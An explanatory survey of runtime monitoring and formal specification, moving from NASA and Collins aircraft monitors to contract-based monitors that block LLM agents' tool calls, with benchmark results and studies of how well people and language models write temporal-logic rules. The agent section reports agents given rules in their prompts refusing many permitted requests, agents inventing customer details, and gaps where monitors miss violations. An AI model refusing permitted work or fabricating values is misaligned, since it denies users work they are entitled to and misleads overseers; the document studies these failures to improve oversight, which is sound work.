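Testing won't reveal every failure, so engineers also check requirements while the system runs. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes how NASA's chain of tools does this for ICAROUS, software that lets unmanned aircraft fly beyond the operator's sight. In the paper's example, an aircraft in flight must stay at least 250 feet (76 metres) horizontally or 50 feet (15 metres) vertically from an intruder.

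**Structured English.** An engineer first writes the requirement in FRETISH, the language used for the dressing robot:

In flight_mode aircraft shall always satisfy horizontal_intruder_distance > 250 | vertical_intruder_distance > 50

The vertical bar means "or". With "and", an intruder a mile away at the same height would count as a violation. The ">" is slightly stricter than the English, which allows exactly 250 feet. This matters little in practice here, but it shows that a formula can differ from its English wording even in a published example.

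**Past-time logic.** FRET then translates the sentence into temporal logic. The operators used so far look forward, but a monitor has only the past to work with, so FRET also produces a version with operators that look back. These include H, "always until now", and S, "since". In essence, the formula is

H (flying → (horizontal > 250 ∨ vertical > 50))

A program can evaluate this without storing the flight's history. If p is the part in brackets, H p is true now if p is true now and H p was true one step earlier, so the monitor only has to store one true-or-false value. Similarly, "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true one step earlier.

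Here is how the monitor would process four readings from an invented flight:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance | 400 ft | 240 ft | 230 ft | 300 ft |
| Vertical distance | 20 ft | 60 ft | 45 ft | 45 ft |
| Far enough apart now (p) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Always far enough apart until now (H p) | yes | yes | no | no |

A tool called Ogma translates the past-time formula into Copilot, a language for writing monitors, and the Copilot compiler turns that into C code. The C code uses a predictable amount of memory and time, which matters on a small flight computer. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) applies the same tools to robots and explains how the monitor runs. The surrounding software updates the monitor's inputs and calls a function named "step". If the requirement is violated, the monitor calls another function, which the user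 has to write.

FRET accepts any variable name, so someone still has to link "horizontal_intruder_distance" by hand to a signal that exists on the aircraft. Someone also has to decide what happens after a violation. In the robot version, the monitor only publishes an empty message, without the time or the distance. In ICAROUS, the plan was to alert the operator, who could then bring the aircraft back to a safe state.

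The ICAROUS work was still in progress in 2020, but NASA researchers later used the chain in a flight simulator for an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues monitored two requirements on the control system and one assumption, that the wind stays at or below 30 knots. They expect the assumption monitor to be the most useful of the three in a real cockpit. Developers can probably remove the other two monitors once they trust the control system, but the wind can exceed 30 knots on any flight.

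They also ran into the effect in the last row of the table. After one gust above 30 knots, the alarm stayed on even when the wind had calmed, because "always until now" can never become true again. They added a reset button. A permanent alarm is correct for an accident investigator, but a pilot needs to know whether the wind is too strong now. Engineers can serve both people by reporting p as well as H p.

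### Handing over to a trusted function

An alert is of little use if the operator can't respond in time. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes an automatic response. It applies to any "complex function" that makers can't certify in the usual way, such as a neural network. A safety monitor checks the function, the aircraft's behaviour or both. If the function isn't working correctly or is steering the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the system disconnects it and starts a simpler recovery function.

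The makers then must show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function are reliable, which is much easier than proving that a property holds for every image a network might receive. They can also improve the network later with fewer new approvals.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a version for taxiing that Collins Aerospace based on the 2017 edition of the standard. A neural network again estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline by conventional methods:

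| Monitor | Method | When the system relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| satellite | adds up the velocity measured by GPS | by default |
| computer vision | looks for the painted line with programmed rules | if GPS is missing or less accurate |
| inertial | adds up measured accelerations | if both of the others are missing |

A selector chooses the most reliable estimate available, and another program issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. This program bases the command on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover. Collins generated the selector and the command program from formal specifications, with a proof that both programs satisfy those specifications.

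To test the design, Collins used badly trained networks. One had seen only morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, and another had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports individual runs but no failure rates, so the tests show that the handover can work but not how often it would.

The inertial monitor shows why the rates matter. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½·b·t² after t seconds. If b is 0.02 metres per second squared, the error is 1 metre after 10 seconds but 9 metres after 30, so this monitor can cover only a short gap. The three monitors can also fail together with the network. For example, thick fog would affect both the computer-vision monitor and the network because both need to see the runway.

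Cofer raises the more general question of whether the monitors and the backup can be simpler than the learned component. For taxiing they can, because the aircraft can stop. For collision avoidance in flight, the next task in the same programme, the Collins design includes a separate "baseline avoidance function". If safe avoidance is itself complex, engineers may have no simple backup for it.

### What the monitor can see

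The separation monitor in ICAROUS relies on measured distances, so if the sensors miss an intruder completely, the monitor receives no distance for it and detects no violation. A monitor that reads only the learned component's output has the same weakness, as when the log showed an empty aisle while the robot passed a crouching worker.

Collins deals with this by giving its monitors other sources of information. Torfah and colleagues go further and advise against letting a TaxiNet monitor use the camera images or the network's output. They suggest inputs such as the weather and the time of day, which the aircraft can measure reliably and which affect whether the network works.

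Sometimes a monitor has only camera images to work from. Hoxha and colleagues compared two designs for a monitor that estimates margins from images. In the first, a network estimates the current distances and speeds, and the monitor stores them. In the second, the network directly estimates summaries such as the smallest margin over the last several steps. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the first design gave tighter bounds over short periods, while the second gave bounds up to four times tighter over long ones.

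A component can also report when its assumptions fail. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that it then output "unknown" or a degraded status instead of a doubtful result. The warehouse detector could do this when the image is too dark, but not when it misses a crouching worker. The robot could respond to "unknown" as if the detector had found a person.

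*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a different check for driving models that write out their reasoning. A monitor compares the path the model generates with the model's own description of the planned manoeuvre. This doesn't require knowledge of the true state, but it would miss a dangerous manoeuvre that matched its description.

### Early enough to act

When the separation monitor reports a violation, the aircraft are already too close. Two drones approaching each other at a combined 100 feet per second would meet in 2.5 seconds if they were 250 feet apart. Predictive monitors are designed to raise the alarm before the violation. How far ahead they must predict, called the prediction horizon, depends mainly on how long the fallback takes.

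Suppose a taxiing aircraft drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and the system needs 1 second to confirm the problem and 4 seconds to brake steadily to a stop. The aircraft drifts 0.5 metres before braking and another metre while braking. To keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the centreline, the monitor must raise the alarm by the time it is 6.5 metres away from the line.

Torfah and colleagues trained a predictive monitor for TaxiNet on 500 simulated runs. For each moment, they recorded the conditions and whether the aircraft mostly met its requirement in the 10 time steps that began 5 steps later. A learning program then built a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the conditions. The first monitor received the weather, the time and the starting position, and it mainly raised alarms on clear afternoons, when the shadow is visible. It missed the skid marks because it received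 no data about them. A second monitor, which also received skid-mark data, switched to a safe controller after 10 steps on the marks and back to TaxiNet afterwards. The simulator supplied this data, but a real aircraft would need a map or another sensor.

#### Checking several possible futures

Many controllers already predict several possible paths before choosing one. Ulus (2026), in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, proposes checking each of them against rules with two parts. The first part looks at what has happened and determines whether the rule applies, and the second states what must be true of the predicted path. A rule for the drone could be

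(¬left S appeared, G (horizontal > 250 ∨ vertical > 50))

In words, if an intruder has appeared and hasn't left since, the drone must keep its distance along the whole predicted path. If flying straight would bring the drone within 100 feet of the intruder at the same height, the monitor rejects that path, but it may accept a turn or a climb.

Checking could be too slow, because a system may generate thousands of paths with hundreds of states each. Ulus reports that the underlying monitoring software takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per state. At 100 nanoseconds, checking one formula on 2,000 paths of 300 states would take 0.06 seconds, which is feasible for a controller that decides ten times a second. But the monitor doesn't check whether the predictions are correct. If the intruder turns unexpectedly, the drone may violate the specification while following an approved path.

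#### Estimating the risk

A monitor can also calculate the probability of a violation. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, consider an aircraft that is about to land while vehicles move near the runway. The monitor receives only noisy estimates of the vehicles' positions. It uses a model, learned from simulations, of how the vehicles move and how the sensors err.

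Since some situations are rare in the simulations, the learned probabilities may be wrong. Skurka and colleagues therefore give each one a range, and the monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow:

M(τ) = max over H of R_H(τ)

Here τ is the sequence of observations, H is any model within the ranges, and R_H(τ) is the probability under H of a violation within a set number of steps.

Suppose the observations suggest a 20% to 40% chance that a vehicle is on the runway. The risk of a collision is 0.5 if it is there and 0.05 if it isn't. The overall risk is then between

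0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14 and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23

If the pilot must abort the landing at a risk of 0.2, the cautious monitor raises the alarm, but a monitor that used the middle value of 30% would calculate a risk of 0.185 and would not raise it.

The experiments support this caution. In a test with two robots, a monitor that used single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while one that used ranges almost never did. False alarms remained modest. But the method must be given the variables that matter, and when Skurka and colleagues withheld some of them in one test, the monitor with ranges also underestimated some risks. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal ones, and learning a model twice that size did not finish within 12 hours. This type of predictive monitoring therefore works on small models,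 but nobody has shown that it works for a busy airport.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also test the assumption that operating data resembles the training data. One common method is to train a second network to compress and rebuild the training images. If this network rebuilds a new image badly, that image is probably unlike the training images. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation.

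A test for unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms, and it can miss errors on familiar inputs. A freshly painted warehouse floor may look unfamiliar even though the detector still finds everyone on it. TaxiNet is an example of the second problem. The versions retrained on the whole runway were trained on images of the intersection but still failed there, and a test for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have raised an alarm.

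This is a good reason to use the test as one source of evidence among several. In the Collins design, a confidence monitor helps the aircraft resume after a temporary SLOW or HALT by checking whether the network's input resembles the training data. The other monitors still measure the aircraft's position. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that detecting an unfamiliar input helps only if later parts of the system act on the warning.

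### False alarms and missed violations

A monitor that raises an alarm on weak evidence misses few violations but interrupts the system often. Suppose one taxiing journey in 10,000 would end in a violation, and a monitor catches 99% of violations but raises a false alarm on 1% of safe journeys. In 10,000 journeys, it raises about 100 false alarms and one real one. A pilot who finds that nearly every alarm is false will probably start to ignore them.

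Torfah and colleagues accept both missed violations and false alarms, because a monitor built never to miss a violation usually raises too many alarms. They treat a missed violation as the worse error. When they adjusted the training accordingly for TaxiNet, the monitor raised more false alarms but missed fewer cases in which the aircraft left the runway.

The right balance depends on what the alarm triggers. In the Collins design, a false SLOW causes a short delay, while a false HALT leaves an aircraft standing on a runway that others may need. Engineers can therefore have the monitor slow the aircraft on weaker evidence than it requires for a halt. A landing aircraft may have no milder response, so engineers setting the threshold for aborting have to weigh the risk of a collision against the cost and risk of flying another circuit.

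## Can rules for language-model agents be specified and checked in the same way?

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Each call names a tool and gives its arguments as text or numbers, so it is as exact as the key press in Jackson's example. A monitor can therefore often read exactly what the agent is about to do, whereas a monitor on an aircraft relies on measurements that may be wrong.

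Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a system that applies the four verdicts for unfinished runs to an agent's tool calls. Its trace is the sequence of the agent's actions, and each tool's result becomes part of the record of the call that produced it. "Next" therefore means the agent's next action, however long the tool takes to respond. The basic propositions are tests that an ordinary program can evaluate:

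| Test on | Example |
|---|---|
| a call | the agent calls the refund tool |
| an argument | the refund amount is at most $42 |
| a result | the approval tool's answer contains "approved" |
| a count | the agent has made at most two transfers in this session |
| the agent's own text | the reply contains a given phrase |

### A refund limit of $42

In ContrAgent's main example, an approval must come before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. As a formula:

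(¬refund U approval) ∧ G (refund → amount ≤ 42)

This is the guarantee of a contract whose only assumption is "true", so it must hold whatever happens in the environment. Another contract might assume that a separate service supplies valid information about who may receive a refund.

ContrAgent treats the assumption and the guarantee as two automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states that read the trace one action at a time. The automaton for "true" has a single state and never leaves it. The one for the guarantee needs three states:

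| Current state | After an approval | After a refund of at most $42 | After a refund above $42 | After any other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | failed | failed | waiting |
| approved | approved | approved | failed | approved |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Suppose the agent looks up an order, obtains approval and then proposes a refund of $50. The lookup leaves the automaton in "waiting", the approval moves it to "approved", and the proposed refund would move it to "failed". Since no later action leads out of "failed", the guarantee would be permanently violated while the assumption still held. ContrAgent calls this verdict FAIL. (If the assumption has permanently failed, the verdict is IDLE, and in all other cases it is ACTIVE.)

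ContrAgent rejects the call before the refund tool runs, so no money moves. It then removes the call from the trace, which returns the automaton to "approved", and sends the agent a message naming the contract that blocked it. The agent can then propose a refund of $42 or less.

In practice, the program keeps the part of the formula that still has to be satisfied and simplifies it after each action, instead of building the whole automaton. After the approval, for example, only G (refund → amount ≤ 42) is left. The time per check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run, and in one test a check typically took about a tenth of a millisecond.

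Even this short rule has gaps. The agent could refund $40 three times, unless another rule limits the number of refunds. The "until" operator also requires an approval to happen eventually, so a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours would end as a violation. For a similar rule, Xiao and colleagues use a version that allows for sessions without a refund:

(¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund

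Finally, nothing in the formula connects the approval to a particular order, so an approval for one order would permit a refund on another.

### Rules that connect one call to another

Several research groups have designed languages for such rules. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, conditions and a response. For example, a rule can require the system to ask the user for confirmation when an agent starts a financial transaction above a set amount. This format suits the $42 limit well because that limit applies to a single call.

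Connecting an approval to the right order requires comparing values from different calls. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, do this for an airline's rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only if the passenger hasn't yet flown any part of it. In words, their formula is:

for every cancellation c, there is a check c′ such that c′ came before c, both concern the same reservation, and c′ found that no flight had been flown

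Another of their rules requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make it up.

*Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences of calls with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. It extends them so that a rule can store a value from one call and compare it with a value in a later call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic for a company's travel rules and tracks each route separately. If the agent must check the distance before booking, a check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

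### A test on seven sets of procedures

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures for a bank, a vehicle-licensing office, a healthcare provider, a hotel, a library, a university and an online market. The procedures permit some of the requested tasks and forbid others. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that are correctly blocked. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and did 40 tasks in each domain:

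| How the rules were applied | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 91% | 32% |
| in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| a second language model judged every call | 24% | 98% |
| contracts | 90% | 98% |

An agent with the rules in its prompt refused many permitted requests, and it refused more as procedures became longer. With ten or more constraints, it completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent with contracts completed all of them. For a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety was 45% with the rules in the prompt and 98% with contracts. Its success rate with contracts was still 68%, because contracts can't make a weak model good at its task.

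These results warrant caution, partly because two of ContrAgent's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software its code derives from. The contracts also come from SOPBench's own procedures, which already list their conditions in a structured form. A company with a vague policy document would first have to specify such conditions, the kind of work that took ten weeks for the dressing robot.

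The contracts also miss some violations. When Xiao and colleagues applied them to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by various models, the contracts caught about 75%. The rest broke rules that the contracts didn't cover. The contracts caught only 55% of the 95 unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. At that rate, they would have raised safety in the live test from 32% to about 69%. Safety actually rose to 98%, so the contracts probably covered the live tasks unusually well.

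### Nearly every successful run broke a rule

The same contracts can evaluate recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The benchmark normally counts a run as successful if the company's database ends up in the right state. Xiao and colleagues added 37 rules, taken from the written policies, that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of the calls.

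One of the rules forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Each model had four attempts at every task, and the next table shows the share of tasks that Claude 3.7 completed in all four:

| Domain | Completed | Completed with no violation | Same, ignoring the rule on mixing text and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
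| retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
| telecoms | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

The zeros are correct, because all three policies contain the rule. But an agent gets the same zero whether it changed an order without permission or merely wrote "Let me check that for you" while looking up the order. In retail, ignoring this rule would move Claude 3.7 from last to first among the four models tested, since none of the others completed more than 52.6% of the tasks even before violations were counted.

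If a score requires no violations, a single rule can determine it, even if breaking that rule does little harm. Requiring four clean runs makes the score stricter. If an agent has a 30% chance of breaking a rule in each run, only about 24% of tasks (0.7⁴) will have four clean runs.

A report is more informative if it gives results for each rule separately and grades the harm that breaking the rule could do, as Delgado Bellamy and colleagues graded the dressing robot's hazards. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini mixed text and tool calls less often than Claude did, but in 46% of its successful telecoms runs it took an action before looking up the customer's data usage, which could lead to the wrong change to someone's account.

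The rule against mixing text and calls may still have a purpose. It forbids an agent from writing "I've refunded you" in the same turn as the refund call, before the result is available. A narrower rule could forbid only such premature claims, but checking it would require a program that can interpret the agent's sentences.

### Tasks that are both safe and correct

SOPBench measures success and safety on different tasks, so its results can't show how often an agent completes a task without breaking any rules. The safe success rate does:

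safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with no violation) / (all tasks)

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 38 studies. In one study they singled out, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were both safe and correct. They list this result as evidence for the claim that enforcing rules reduces the safe success rate.

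The study itself doesn't show a reduction. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two small models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with and without a checker that knew the company's policy:

| Model and domain | Completed, no checker | Safe success, no checker | Completed, with checker | Safe success, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
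| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without the checker, so blocking can't have caused the low figures. If anything, the checker helped slightly. Its main drawback was extra computation. Agents with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax".

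The 94% blocking rate, which applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in retail, probably leaves out the violations that the checker failed to recognise. A later audit found violations in 93.7% of that model's retail runs. As with Claude 3.7, nearly all of these were of one type, in which the agent used customer or order details that it couldn't have obtained from the conversation or the database. If about 320 of the 345 retail runs with the policy checker contained such a violation, a 94% blocking rate would mean that the checker had rejected some 5,000 other proposals in those runs. But the whole study recorded only 2,414 sequences of rejections, and over 95% of those were single rejections.

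### Why contracts did so much better

The two studies differ in several ways that favour ContrAgent. For example, without any checks, its agent completed 91% of permitted tasks, while the two small models in the other study completed between 5% and 29% of theirs, and a checker can't make an agent complete a task that is too hard for it.

The checkers also differed. Sah and colleagues used the same small language model as agent and checker, with different instructions, whereas ContrAgent evaluates formulas. A language model reading a conversation can easily overlook that a customer number has no source. Sah and colleagues recommend checking this directly with a program that records where each value came from.

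#### Blocking with and without a way forward

He and colleagues have the agent write a plan before it acts, as a graph of steps and conditions. A verifier then checks every path through the plan against the rules. For example, if a plan would cancel a reservation without first checking whether the passenger has flown, the agent has to repair the plan. While the agent works, a monitor blocks forbidden calls. After a block, the agent can consult the plan to find a permitted next step.

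They tested this on τ²-bench with newer models and measured safe success. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Checks | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52.0% | 46.5% |
| AgentSpec rules | 56.0% | 37.7% |
| verified plan and monitor | 88.0% | 90.4% |

Without any checks, about half the tasks were both safe and correct, so the under-5% figure doesn't apply to this stronger model. Rules that mainly block actions helped a little in one domain and made results worse in the other. The verified plan helped much more, but it raised the cost of an airline task from about $0.32 to $0.80.

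The comparison favours Soteria on violations, because the same formulas control its monitor and determine what counts as a violation, so it was bound to have none. He and colleagues also corrected and added formulas while auditing the results. But the plan also helped the agent finish its work. In the airline domain, Opus 4.6 completed 88% of tasks with the plan and monitor, compared with 64% without checks, even counting those with violations. The gain was smaller on a third benchmark, made up of long computer tasks, where safe success rose from 11.6% to 18.6%.

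MENTOR provides a more direct comparison because Anand and colleagues used the same procedure to write its rules and those for AgentSpec. When MENTOR blocks a call, it also suggests one that would comply, such as checking the distance before booking a flight. It reminds the agent of unfinished duties as well. With Google's Gemma 4, the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts was:

| Checks | Retail | Business operations |
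|---|---|---|
| none | 16% | 51% |
| AgentSpec rules | 19% | 62% |
| MENTOR | 40% | 72% |

Blocking alone helped in both domains, but advice helped more. Without advice, agents often kept repeating a blocked call. Dantas and colleagues report a similar result for Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one. Agent-C raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed from 66.1% to 70.6% while eliminating the violations it checks for.

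So blocking doesn't have to reduce an agent's usefulness, but a designer should give the agent a permitted way to continue. ContrAgent's messages can do this too, with instructions such as calling the policy-checking tool before issuing a refund.

#### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for the verifier tax "very low", the lowest of four grades, partly because it comes from a single unreplicated study on one benchmark. The grade means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Six of the other eight main claims in their review received the same grade.

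Their review also has weaknesses. One person originally screened the papers, and a later check by three people found 11 relevant papers that were missing. The newer results for ContrAgent, Soteria and MENTOR don't settle the question either, because the people who built each system also tested it.

### Harms that tool calls don't reveal

An agent can cause harm through what it writes, without calling any tools, for example by giving dangerous medical advice, misleading a customer about a contract or insulting someone. Anand and colleagues say that MENTOR can't ensure that an agent's written answers are correct. ContrAgent can search the agent's text for a phrase, but a search for "diabetes" would miss a message that reveals the illness with "remember to take your insulin".

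ContrAgent's results on R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent runs, show the same limit. The contracts detected 87% of the unsafe runs but missed those whose safety depended on meaning rather than procedure.

Other rules depend on facts that aren't in the trace. Suppose an airline allows refunds only for passengers who were ill. A monitor can require the agent to call a tool that looks for a medical certificate, but it can't check whether the certificate is genuine. Xiao and colleagues' set of 37 rules leaves out those that need facts from the company's database. Requiring a lookup, as He and colleagues do for flights already flown, brings such a fact into the trace, but the database may still be wrong or out of date. Its accuracy is then a domain assumption, like the assumption about the warehouse robot's brakes.

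A call can also have effects that its arguments don't make obvious. When a call runs a program, for example, a simple text search may not reveal that the program deletes the wrong files. Checking the result afterwards is too late to prevent the deletion. Xiao and colleagues point out that their system can withhold a tool's result from the agent but can't undo what the tool has already done.

Some systems use another language model for conditions that depend on meaning. *Sapien* lets people write these conditions in ordinary English and passes them to a classifier. MENTOR uses a language model to turn requests and tool results into labels for its formulas. In the travel example, an agent may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. If the model labels "I'd really like to be there by Tuesday" as an urgent reason and economy is full, the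 agent can book business class without violating any formula. The monitor then depends on a learned component, just as the warehouse robot's speed controller depends on its person-detector, so someone has to state and test an assumption about how often the labels are right.

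## How can anyone tell whether a specification says what was meant?

Monitors, verifiers and falsifiers all take their formula as given. If the formula is wrong, they can work perfectly and still approve a dangerous system. Suppose the warehouse robot may be in the loading bay only while the bay's gate is open. A correct formula is

G (in bay → gate open)

There are three different ways for this to go wrong:

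- **Mistranslation:** an engineer writes G (gate open → in bay). This forces the robot into the bay whenever the gate is open, and lets it stay there after the gate closes.
- **Omitted hazard:** the formula matches the requirement, but nobody thought of lorries. The robot can obey the formula and still drive into the path of a lorry that is reversing into the bay.
- **Empty satisfaction:** the formula is right, but the robot never entered the bay during testing. The "if" part was always false, so a robot that ignores the gate would have passed too.

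Comparing the formula with the English requirement can reveal the mistranslation, but not the omitted hazard, because the English omits it too. The comparison also can't reveal the empty satisfaction, because that depends on what the robot did.

### Can people judge a formula by reading it?

Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, but no paper had tested it on anyone except its own authors, so they ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

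Participants saw a small grid on which a blue team plays capture the flag. Blue has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who don't move. After some practice questions, each participant judged 30 specifications for blue's movements, picked at random from a set of 60. There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
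- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted ones that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan, even though the same specification could also allow losing plans.

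Participants familiar with formal methods did only somewhat better, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also presented some specifications as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only problem.

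People might do better on a real project, since the task was new to every participant and a correct answer earned only 67 cents. But the specifications contained only 17 to 49 symbols, and most mobile robots need much longer ones, which could be harder to check. Siu and colleagues don't use the results to predict how well people would check real robots.

Reasoning about every possible plan is also harder than judging a single run. In an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, students and researchers who knew temporal logic judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, though people again seemed to have more trouble with traces that violated the formula. It therefore makes sense for a program to search for suspicious runs and for people to judge them one at a time.

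### How well do language models translate requirements?

If people find formulas hard to check, it matters how often the translator gets them right. The most widely quoted figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which asked language models to translate descriptions of simple tasks into PDDL, a language for planning problems. The tasks were stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal, and a program called a planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

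The same goal can have several correct translations. With three blocks, for example, "b1 is on b2 and b2 is on b3" implies that b3 is on the table, so a correct translation can state that fact or leave it out. Zuo and colleagues therefore wrote a program that adds all such implied facts to the goal and turns each problem into a graph. The program then checks whether the model's graph matches the reference answer's, ignoring object names.

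OpenAI's GPT-4o, without any extra training, produced the following:

| Test | Share of GPT-4o's translations that passed |
|---|---|
| a program can read the translation | 96.1% |
| a planner can solve the problem | 94.4% |
| the problem is the one described | 24.8% |

So nearly three quarters of the problems that a planner could solve did not match the intended task. The best result, 34.2%, came from Google's Gemma 2 27B after training on examples from this benchmark. Zuo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1-mini and two smaller Gemma 2 models. Dantas and colleagues cite the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe.

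Many of GPT-4o's errors came from adding type labels to objects, which these versions of the tasks don't use. Scores rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored the labels, so these figures don't show that models misunderstand three quarters of all requirements.

Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, found that half of the benchmark's floor-tile problems, 3,086 in all, contradict their own reference answers. These make up about a fifth of the test set, so even a perfect translator would score only about 80%. The contradictions don't explain most of GPT-4o's errors.

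Newer results on the same benchmark are better but still poor. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), showing a model a few worked examples raised the share of correct translations from 26.7% to 41.7%. A translation that the planning tools accepted could still fail to match the reference. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) lists some ways this happens. A model may weaken the goal, leave out constraints or change what an action does, and the resulting problem may still be solvable.

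#### Translation into temporal logic

Planning problems are not safety requirements, so a more relevant test is Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. They then judged all 450 formulas by hand:

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of five attempts correct |
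|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

With only 15 requirements, small differences between the models mean little, and newer models may do better. The five-attempt results in the right-hand column are useful only if someone can recognise the correct attempt, and Siu's participants did badly at a similar task.

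The errors were concentrated in a few requirements. One states that only the person who started a call can talk and that the other users can only listen. The models were right 27% of the time, often because they wrote a rule for the speaker and forgot the listeners, or the reverse. Another requirement permits a manual override except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of its translations were correct, and GPT 5-mini produced

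G ((automatic ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override permitted)

This requires the system to permit the override in normal conditions, but it never forbids it. If EMCON is active, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whether or not the system permits the override. The missing half is

G ((EMCON ∨ HERO) → ¬override permitted)

But simply adding this half creates a conflict. If conditions are normal now and EMCON begins in the next step, the first formula requires the system to permit the override in that step and the second forbids it. No system could satisfy both, just as no robot could satisfy two of the dressing requirements. Removing the X from the first formula resolves the conflict.

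### Translating back and looking at examples

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into plain language. Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model to explain how the parts of its formula matched the parts of the requirement, and found the explanations especially helpful for difficult translations. However, the same model wrote both the formula and the explanation, so the explanation may describe the intended meaning rather than what the formula requires. FRET avoids this by using fixed rules to derive its explanations from the requirement. But Siu's participants did no better with English text than with formulas, so a correct explanation may not be enough.

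Example traces make an error easier to see. Here are three for GPT 5-mini's formula, each staying the same from one step to the next, with the system in automatic mode:

| EMCON active | Override permitted | What the requirement implies | What the formula implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | acceptable | acceptable |
| no | no | violation | violation |
| yes | yes | violation | acceptable |

Someone who tries only the first two traces will conclude that the formula is fine. The third trace reveals the error, and people can see that this trace should be a violation without understanding temporal logic.

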